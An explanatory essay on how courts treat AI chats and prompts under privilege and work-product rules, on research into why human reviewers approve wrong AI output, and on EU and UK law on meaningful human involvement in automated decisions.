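The concession probably made the case look simpler than it was, because what the lawyers had told Heppner presumably influenced what Claude wrote. Rakoff held in a footnote that Heppner had given up any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Rakoff also ruled quickly on a question that no American court seemed to have answered before. The prosecutors filed their motion on February 6, and he ruled aloud on February 10 and issued a written opinion a week later. Heppner's side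 filed no response before the hearing, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Public AI Use Not Privileged*.

### The remark about Kovel

While discussing the third element, Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent. He cited *Kovel*, the 1961 case about a law firm's accountant.

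This was an aside rather than a holding, because no lawyer had directed Heppner and the outcome didn't depend on the remark. Other judges are free to ignore it. It also addresses only some of the obstacles Rakoff had identified. *Kovel* would help with the objection that Claude is not a lawyer, because the accountant was not one either. It would not overcome the privacy policy, so Heppner might have lost even if his lawyers had told him to use the same account. A page earlier, Rakoff had also endorsed the view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which he thought could not exist between a user and Claude. Perhaps the relationship between Heppner and his lawyers would have been enough, with Claude as their go-between, but Rakoff did not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

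Some commentary reads too much into the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* presents the aside under the heading "The Court's Invitation". The law firm Ogletree reports that Rakoff found *Kovel* inapplicable partly because the lawyers did not need the AI to understand their client, but the written opinion contains no such finding. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) suggests that the outcome might have been different if Heppner had used a business version of an AI tool that kept inputs confidential. That would have removed one of Rakoff's grounds, but Heppner would still have used a tool that is not a lawyer, and without his lawyers' direction.

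If one of the lawyers had written to Heppner in 2025, "Please use Claude to organise your thoughts before we meet," Heppner might have produced the same 31 documents, word for word. Rakoff's aside concerns only whether the lawyers directed Heppner *to use* Claude, so this one sentence might have been enough for *Kovel* to apply. Yet the lawyers' direction would have been nominal, because they would have had no influence on what the documents said.

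### Four rulings that protected AI chats

On the same day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, protected a litigant's AI material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT and other tools to prepare her case. The defendants demanded everything connected with that use, arguing that she had given up work-product protection by typing her material into the tools.

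Patti refused because a party gives up this protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and he considered AI programs "tools, not persons". He also feared that the opposite rule would end the protection in "nearly every modern drafting environment", according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

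*Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March, also involved an employee without a lawyer. The judge protected the analysis the employee had developed with AI, but ordered him to name any AI tool he had used with his opponent's confidential information. The judge also barred both sides from putting such information into an AI tool unless the contract prohibited the provider from training on it or disclosing it.

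In the New York case *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs demanded a self-represented defendant's entire ChatGPT account directly from OpenAI. Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled the demand on June 4, agreeing with the defendant that his use of ChatGPT was like making notes on a legal pad or discussing strategy with a colleague.

The fourth ruling, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, came from the Texas Business Court a day earlier and involved a company executive's conversations with ChatGPT about his own litigation. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations in private and then protected them, except for some pages that he did not consider work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He ordered the executive's side to identify every document from the other party that it had shared with ChatGPT.

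The judges in these rulings did not require any direction from a lawyer, because civil work-product rules cover what parties prepare for themselves. They therefore did not disagree with Rakoff about how much direction a lawyer has to give. The Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party" in anticipation of litigation, and the federal civil rule is similar. A National Law Review article explains the result in *Warner* on the ground that a plaintiff without a lawyer is her own counsel. That explanation also fits *Morgan* and *Assini*, but not *Tate*, where the party had lawyers. The wording of the Texas rule explains *Tate* better.

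So work-product protection may cover an employee's AI chats in a civil case even if the company's lawyers didn't direct them. Dickinson Wright's *Dear Counsel, Meet Exhibit A* advises readers who want the protection to make sure that such conversations are "at the direction" of counsel. That is more than the rule in *Tate* requires, but it is prudent because nobody knows which judge will hear a later dispute.

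Lawyers who write their own prompts have the strongest claim to keeping them from discovery. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes two California decisions, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), that protected prompts lawyers wrote to investigate an AI company's model. In *Tremblay*, the judge treated the prompts as opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking and has almost absolute protection.

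The lawyers in those cases shaped the work, at least by choosing what to ask. But they used the AI themselves, not through a client or expert, so the judges did not have to decide whether a lawyer's instructions had influenced someone else's use of it. Arnold & Porter's May 2026 survey sorts the decisions into four kinds of situation, none of which is a client using AI on a lawyer's instructions.

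### Was Rakoff right?

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the result. They note that if Heppner had searched Google for ways to defend a securities fraud case and given his lawyers a printout, the printout would not have been privileged. But they argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer and that no lawyer had directed its use. By also relying on Anthropic's privacy policy, he put at risk the privilege of material stored in other ordinary software. Email and document services have similar terms, and lawyers routinely store privileged files with them. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that Google's terms had not ended a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

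They also worry about clients with little money. A defendant who speaks no English might use an AI translator to talk to a lawyer, which is nearly the situation Judge Friendly imagined in *Kovel*. By their figures, a human interpreter for legal work costs $50 to $150 an hour and a forensic accountant $300 to $500. If clients keep the privilege only when their helper is human, those who can't afford one will lose it.

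Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, go further. In their article *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, they argue that Rakoff treated Claude as a person. Telling an outsider a secret normally destroys the privilege because the outsider might testify about it, be forced to produce it or choose to reveal it. Claude, they argue, can't testify or decide to betray a confidence. This is persuasive about Claude but less so about the company that runs it. The plaintiffs in *Assini* tried to get the chats from OpenAI precisely because OpenAI had something to hand over. (The same is true of an email provider, of course, and few people think that using email destroys privilege.)

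The best defence of the ruling is Langan, Herrera and Nugent's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (2026). They argue that training makes a consumer chatbot different from a storage service. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from several commercial models, including an older version of Claude, so a distinctive fact typed by one user could conceivably appear in another user's answer. They accept that the risk may be very small. On work product, they point out that the Second Circuit had used the words "by or at the behest of counsel" for 23 years, and a trial judge must follow the appeals court above him.

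The argument from precedent seems stronger than the one from training, at least for criminal cases. It's weaker as a defence of how Rakoff treated *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier decision that protected a litigant's own preparation. He disagreed with *Shih* without discussing the federal civil rule that governed it, which expressly covers material a party prepares. If he meant his view to apply in civil cases too, it is hard to reconcile with that rule's text.

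In criminal cases, the rule on pretrial discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, exempts documents "made by the defendant". Rakoff held that this exemption did not protect Heppner's documents because the FBI had seized them under a search warrant. If prosecutors had requested them in discovery instead, Heppner might have been able to withhold them.

Curl and Kshirsagar make the stronger argument about confidentiality for any tool that doesn't train on what users type. A consumer account that does is a harder case. *Warner* and *Morgan* do not resolve that question, because the judges applied the more forgiving test for work product. Telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the material is likely to reach an opponent.

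### The expert's missing prompts

Unlike these disputes, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, which some accounts call *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, raised the question of how a person had steered an AI system. The foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell-related companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert witness, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had to draw on a large collection of the companies' documents.

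Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, a computational scientist, discussed what to search for. Kaurov then ran the documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private Microsoft cloud service, and Oreskes read the ones the model picked out. She described the method in testimony as using "AI as a sieve", according to Kelly Twigger's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026). The foundation told the companies that the team had not stored its experimental prompts, and no complete record of the prompts exists.

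In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used to produce the report. He reasoned that the other side is entitled to examine an expert's method, and that Oreskes's method included using AI to narrow down the documents. The two sides had agreed in 2024 which expert materials to exchange, but the agreement did not mention AI. Farrish did not accept that the prompts were protected notes, drafts or communications, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*. The companies later opposed a delay, arguing that AI is not entitled to "special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) reports.

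District Judge Vernon Oliver paused the order in June and upheld it in November, probably on November 20. That date appears in Twigger's timeline and in Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), an account on a campaigning website whose writer used ChatGPT to help draft it. The heading of Twigger's article gives November 6 and 11 instead. Oliver added a second reason for the order, which was that experts must disclose the basis for their opinions in their reports, and that basis includes the prompts that determined which documents Oreskes saw. The foundation has until December 18, 2026 to comply, but it cannot hand over any prompts that were not kept.

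Oliver's second reason is directly relevant to what shaping means. Suppose one prompt asked for every document that discusses sea-level rise, and another asked for documents in which managers admit that sea-level rise threatens the terminal. Oreskes might have read both sets with equal care and arrived at different histories. She would have noticed any irrelevant document that the model had included, but she could not have noticed a relevant one that it had left out unless she or Kaurov had also checked a sample of the rejected documents.

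None of this suggests that Oreskes's conclusions are wrong, and neither judge said they were. She seems to have done a good deal of real work, since she helped decide what to look for and she read the results. But without the prompts, an outsider cannot tell how much of the selection was her judgement, how much was Kaurov's, and how much came from the model's interpretation of a vague instruction.

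Lawyers can therefore usually keep secret the prompts they write to plan a case, but experts who will testify have to reveal theirs. A party might respond by having its lawyers run the searches and give the expert only the results. Oliver's reasoning might still apply, because the prompts would determine what the expert saw, but he did not have to decide that.

In a memorandum on December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the human instructions and decisions around its use of AI, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The memorandum creates no new duty to keep records, but a company without them may find it harder to show that a person was in charge.

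### How far *Kovel* carries over

*Kovel* concerns a human intermediary between a client and a lawyer, so a judge who applies it to an AI system must first treat the system as something like a person. Patti declined to do that in *Warner*. If AI is a tool, a client who uses it to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer is much like one who types up notes, and doesn't need *Kovel*. If AI is more like an accountant, *Kovel* may help, but the client has then disclosed something to an outsider and must show that the exchange was confidential.

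Curl and Kshirsagar criticise Rakoff for mixing two views of Claude, as a professional and as a tool. Lawyers who rely on his aside may be tempted to do the same, arguing that Claude is enough like a professional to count as the lawyer's agent, but that typing into it discloses nothing because it is a tool.

Treating AI like a person also makes *Ackert* relevant. In that case, a client lost its claim to privilege because its investment banker had told its lawyer things the client did not know. Suppose a lawyer asks a client to put five years of Portuguese invoices through an AI system and bring back an English summary. The system's role is close to that of the interpreter in *Kovel*. But if the system adds that three of the invoices look like tax fraud and suggests a defence, it is supplying facts and ideas of its own, as the banker did. An interpreter asked only to translate would probably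 have stopped at the summary, but AI systems often do both in one answer. A judge might have to separate the translation from the added analysis line by line.

Heppner's reports on what he might argue about the law were probably mostly of the second kind. *Ackert* could therefore have defeated his claim to attorney-client privilege even if his lawyers had told him to write them, though it wouldn't necessarily have affected work-product protection. Rakoff did not mention the case.

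Friendly's requirement that the client want the lawyer's advice, not the helper's, is also harder to meet with a chatbot. A client using one to organise bank records can ask in the next message whether to plead guilty, and is then seeking the chatbot's advice. The log would at least show when this happened. The trial judge in *Kovel* had no such precise evidence of why the client had talked to the accountant.

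In *Kovel*, Friendly did not require the lawyer to direct every step, or even to be present when the client talked to the accountant. Nothing in Rakoff's aside in *Heppner* requires a lawyer to approve each prompt either, though a cautious lawyer might conclude from the case that lawyers must direct every step of a client's AI use.

Step-by-step direction would still be useful evidence in a dispute, even though it is a poor summary of what *Kovel* requires. Clark Hill lost its privilege claim because other records contradicted its contract. A lawyer who chose the questions for a client's AI system, rejected a poor answer and narrowed the next request would have much better records to show a sceptical judge.

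Because *Kovel* requires so little direction, a successful privilege claim under it would be weak evidence that the lawyer shaped the AI's work. It would show that the exchange was confidential and that the client used the system to get the lawyer's advice, but the lawyer might not have influenced the output at all.

It would be even weaker evidence of checking, because errors in the output don't affect the privilege. Courts deal with accuracy through other rules. Lee and colleagues report that since June 2026, New York has required lawyers to confirm that their filings contain no fabricated citations and to certify that they have done so. A lawyer could also sign that certificate without looking up any of the cases.

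## Why do people approve AI output that is wrong?

A lawyer who certifies citations without looking them up is rubber-stamping, and the reason may simply be haste. It is harder to explain why reviewers miss so many mistakes when they are trying to find them. Experiments point to several causes. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to stay close to it, and their attention drifts when errors are rare. Checking also takes effort, and reviewers may feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Sometimes they don't know enough to recognise the error. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others, and the usual explanation, that people trust machines too much, accounts for only part of the problem.

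### Missing an error and following one

Much of the early research dates from the 1990s, when airlines were automating more of the cockpit. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

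Skitka's group asked 80 students to fly simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their other instruments contradicted every one. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. An employer who looked only at total accuracy would have concluded, probably correctly, that the aid was worth having. But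 the aid made people worse only at the events where it failed, and a human supervisor is there to catch those failures.

Omission errors seem harder to prevent than commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that adding a second crew member reduced neither. A trained person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when a warning is missing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, cite a similar result from visual search experiments by Matzen and colleagues. Participants found it harder to notice objects the AI had missed than to reject its false alarms. Naomi Oreskes, the expert witness in the Shell case, had the same difficulty noticing any relevant documents that GPT-4o left out.

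### Staying close to the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate near the first value one sees. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how teachers respond to a wrong mark. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Each of its five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

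When work that deserved an 8 had been marked too harshly, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had marked it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When work that deserved a 2 had been marked too leniently, the average errors were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, which is not a significant difference. The study therefore found more deference to the AI only when the mark was too harsh. The estimate for the lenient mark was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size, although a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

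The label had a small effect compared with the errors that teachers left in place under either label. The suggested mark was wrong by three points and the list of answers showed the size of the error, but teachers removed only between a third and a little over half of it. Goulas and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring on the suggested mark. That is probably right, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may have other causes. For example, a teacher who gives 4 to work that deserves 2 may want to encourage a struggling student. Several teachers wrote in their comments that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

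Experiments that vary when people see the AI's suggestion give better evidence of anchoring. In one that Romeo and Conti describe, Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's advice first improved the doctors' diagnoses overall but also drew them towards its mistakes. Doctors who diagnosed first had different problems. They tended to stick to their answer when the AI disagreed and could become too confident in it when the AI agreed.

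An anchor can also affect what evidence people look for. In an experiment with 265 radiologists and other physicians, also included in the review, Gaube and colleagues found that doctors looked for signs that would confirm the advice they had received. Ruth's search for the missing licence went wrong in this way. Someone who reads the file before the draft may notice the licence while looking for something else.

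### Attention when errors are rare

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On this account, a reviewer can miss an error without being lazy or gullible. If a system is nearly always right, it is sensible to focus mostly on other work, but the reviewer is then likely to miss the occasional failure. A person who runs five AI agents while writing a report is in much the same position as the students using joysticks in Skitka's study.

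Suppose one rejection letter in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes. Ruth would then spend about 33 hours checking for each error she could find. Because nearly every draft would be fine, she would learn to expect that, and would probably read the 180th letter less carefully than the third.

This mechanism is plausible and should matter more as AI systems improve, but the recent experiments on AI advice hardly test it. To study how people respond to errors, an experimenter has to include many of them. In three of the experiments that now provide the main evidence for automation bias, between 30% and 57% of the suggestions that counted were wrong. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, which is closer to the error rate of a good modern system, but a simulated flight is a very different task from reading a report.

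### The effort of checking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when correcting the AI takes more work. They asked 2,784 online workers to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Each worker saw ten tables and had to say whether the AI's figure for each was correct. Half the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the right value.

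Workers who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected an AI's figure rejected fewer figures and let more of the wrong ones through. The researchers conclude that people avoid the extra work. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics. The extra step therefore did not make people worse judges overall. It might even have helped some of them, since anyone who looked for the right value and found the AI's figure again would realise it was correct. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on the job, but a clerk whose task is to stop rare but harmful errors should not have to do extra work for each objection.

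The researchers also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but the workers may also have already been trying about as hard as they could.

The AI's early performance didn't matter either. Workers who saw it get the first three figures right did about as well on the remaining seven tables as workers who saw it get all three wrong. By contrast, in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, people who first saw a system's strengths later relied on it more and made more errors. Perhaps three figures are too few to change what people already believe about AI.

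The errors that workers missed suggest that not knowing the reporting rules was a bigger problem than lack of effort. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistake such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but workers could see why only if they knew about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so many workers must have been applying a plausible but mistaken idea of the rules.

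They did not slow down at the errors either, spending an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. On the later tables the average was 48 seconds, the same as Paul spent on each rejection letter. That was enough time to find most swapped digits because the table was on the same screen, whereas Paul would have had to open another file.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder an output is to verify, the more readily people defer to the machine. Lack of knowledge and lack of effort are difficult to separate as causes, because a reviewer who lacks the knowledge could often acquire it. But that may take a week, while approving the output takes a second.

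### Sharing responsibility with a machine

There is weaker evidence that people check less because they feel the machine is partly responsible. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers how responsible and how able they thought the original marker was. They estimate that perceived responsibility accounts for about 47% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, and perceived ability for about 73%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the two overlap. The teachers answered after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying them.

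The paper is also inconsistent about ability. It explains the result by claiming that the AI label raised the marker's perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but it also reports that teachers rated human markers as more able in both situations. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the finding that the label affected the marks doesn't depend on this explanation, which is much less certain.

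Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to change how accountable airline pilots felt during simulated flights, but the accountability they imposed had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Romeo and Conti report that Kupfer and colleagues found a similar result with 93 people who used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Stressing the participants' responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly, but telling them about the system's possible errors did.

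There is little reason to expect that people will check AI output more carefully just because they have to sign for it. Signing lets reviewers know that they are responsible, but the experiments in which participants were told this found no clear benefit. Those participants could not lose a licence or face a lawsuit, though, and a real threat of that kind might work better.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. The judges who rejected Sequa's sworn statements about its accountants were worried about witnesses with an interest in the outcome, but these pilots seem to have been honestly mistaken. This suggests that a sincere reviewer can also give a false account of having checked.

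### Doctors with a flawed chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

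The doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

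These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they got the first diagnosis right in only about 62% of the three flawed ones. The errors would then have raised the share of wrong diagnoses from roughly one in ten to nearly four in ten, even though some of the doctors never looked at the recommendations.

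The trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because every doctor could consult the chatbot. The difference combines the harm from bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. The review of AI in medical education describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured accuracy without AI advice. Their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI was wrong, so at least part of the harm probably comes from the bad advice.

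Experienced people are less likely to approve wrong AI output, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

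### Is the problem too much trust?

There is some evidence that people may approve wrong output partly because they trust AI too much. In a study of 2,784 workers by Beck and colleagues, 1,230 had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is a correlation, since attitudes can't be assigned at random, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for those characteristics and for time spent on the task.

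The 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, with 19,774 participants in total, do not support the idea that trust alone explains why people approve wrong output. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. Two decades earlier, the students in Skitka's study guessed that their aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Although they trusted it too little on the whole, they still followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions.

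These results are less puzzling if people can follow a suggestion without trusting the system that made it. A radiologist can think poorly of an AI product and still have its rating in mind while looking at the image. The radiologist may also be tired or find the rating hard to disprove. Romeo and Conti treat task complexity, workload, the order of advice and the effort of verification as causes in their own right. They see more promise in getting people to engage with the output than in having the AI explain it, since explanations often made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

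Knowing a little about AI may not help much. In an experiment where 9,000 people classified aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn found that those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. A 20-hour course like the one the Pakistani doctors took could conceivably lead a wary person to rely on AI too much. Their trial can't show whether it did, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

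Goulas and colleagues found something similar among teachers. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or felt less confident. These differences are tentative because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. Still, an office's keenest AI user may not be the best person to review the AI's work.

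### Rejecting advice that is right

People also reject machine advice that is correct. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and Medical Economics reports that it appears in roughly 75% of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. That figure is a share of experiments designed to look for aversion, not a share of people. Romeo and Conti similarly selected studies on automation bias or overreliance, so neither body of research can show which mistake is more common at work.

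People can have access to an AI that outperforms them and gain little from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through a set of written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access did not necessarily reject its advice, since some may have asked it poor questions or not asked at all.

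Beck and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner example, because all the workers saw the same suggestion. Nearly four fifths of them rejected the correct figure in the table that required specialist knowledge. Workers who were sceptical of AI also rejected more correct figures overall than the others. Their scepticism helped in this experiment because four of the last seven figures were wrong. If only one figure in 200 were wrong, the same habit would lead them to reject many more correct figures than wrong ones, and they might well be less accurate than the others.

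Some studies suggest that people accept or doubt AI advice depending on whether it agrees with what they already think. In three of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, researchers found this pattern and no general tendency to follow the machine. Selten and colleagues found it among 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan among 114 people making mental health diagnoses. In the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide whether to end teachers' contracts using an algorithm's scores. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one.

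If Ruth accepts every rejection that fits her first impression of an applicant and questions every one that doesn't, she will catch only the errors that contradict that impression. She could then object often and still have a low catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she changes or rejects.

Romeo and Conti doubt that this explains everything, since it can't account for the radiologists who disliked the AI's advice and followed it anyway. The two accounts are compatible, because a reviewer with a firm opinion may hold to it despite the AI's advice, while one who has not yet formed an opinion may adopt the AI's.

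### Professionals at work over months

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions with unfamiliar systems. The Greek teachers marked one exercise each, the online workers saw ten tables, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Most randomised trials of chatbots in diagnosis use written cases instead of live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again next week, and any of these might expose a wrong suggestion that would seem right in a written case.

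People who use one system for months may learn where it fails. An experienced user of a coding agent might know that it handles date formats badly and check those first, which nobody in a one-off experiment could do. Real work also has consequences that experiments lack. A teacher who approves an unfair mark from an AI may have to explain it to an angry parent.

Other features of ordinary work would make the problem worse. Experiments are too short to show much about boredom and fatigue, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Participants also know that someone is watching them, and they see far more errors than most people would tolerate in a system they use every day. A doctor who found that three of six recommendations were wrong would probably stop using the tool.

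There is some evidence that automation bias occurs in medical practice as well as in artificial experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This acceptance rate is far below the radiologists' failure rates with the mammograms, but the patients, task and machine all differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the setting.

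The longest-term risk is that reviewers lose the skills they need to check AI output. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this loss of skill among endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, after they worked with AI assistance. An afternoon-long experiment cannot detect it because participants still have the skills they learned before they used AI.

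## When does the law count a decision as made by a human?

Under UK and EU law, a decision to reject a job applicant can count as made by software even if a person pressed the button. Organisations have extra duties when their software decides alone, so they benefit from saying that a human decided.

### The duties that come with an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person state their view, contest the decision and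 ask for a human to intervene.

The organisation also has to explain the logic of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. If the organisation thinks these are a trade secret, it can't refuse to answer and has to put that claim to a regulator or court.

Getting this classification wrong can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it. The software deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case.

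Uber has appealed. The company said that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The two sides disagree about whether anyone reviewed the decisions at all, so the case shows little about how good a review has to be.

An organisation can avoid these duties by giving a person a real part in each decision or, more easily, by describing its system as an aid to human judgement. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that many UK organisations call their systems "decision support". Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported any automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that the practice is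 rare because many systems keep some human involvement. It also cites a government survey on AI adoption in which 84% of organisations said they checked automated outputs. But these organisations were describing themselves, and the ICO's study of recruiters, published the same month, gives good reason to doubt such descriptions.

### What the UK test asks

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR has permitted most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

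The regulator, the ICO, interprets "meaningful" in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment. The test is whether a person could really influence the decision before it took effect and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Roughly, reviewers have authority if their employer lets them overrule the system, discretion if they may use their own judgement about when to do so, and competence if they know enough to recognise a bad result. If a reviewer just applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is solely automated.

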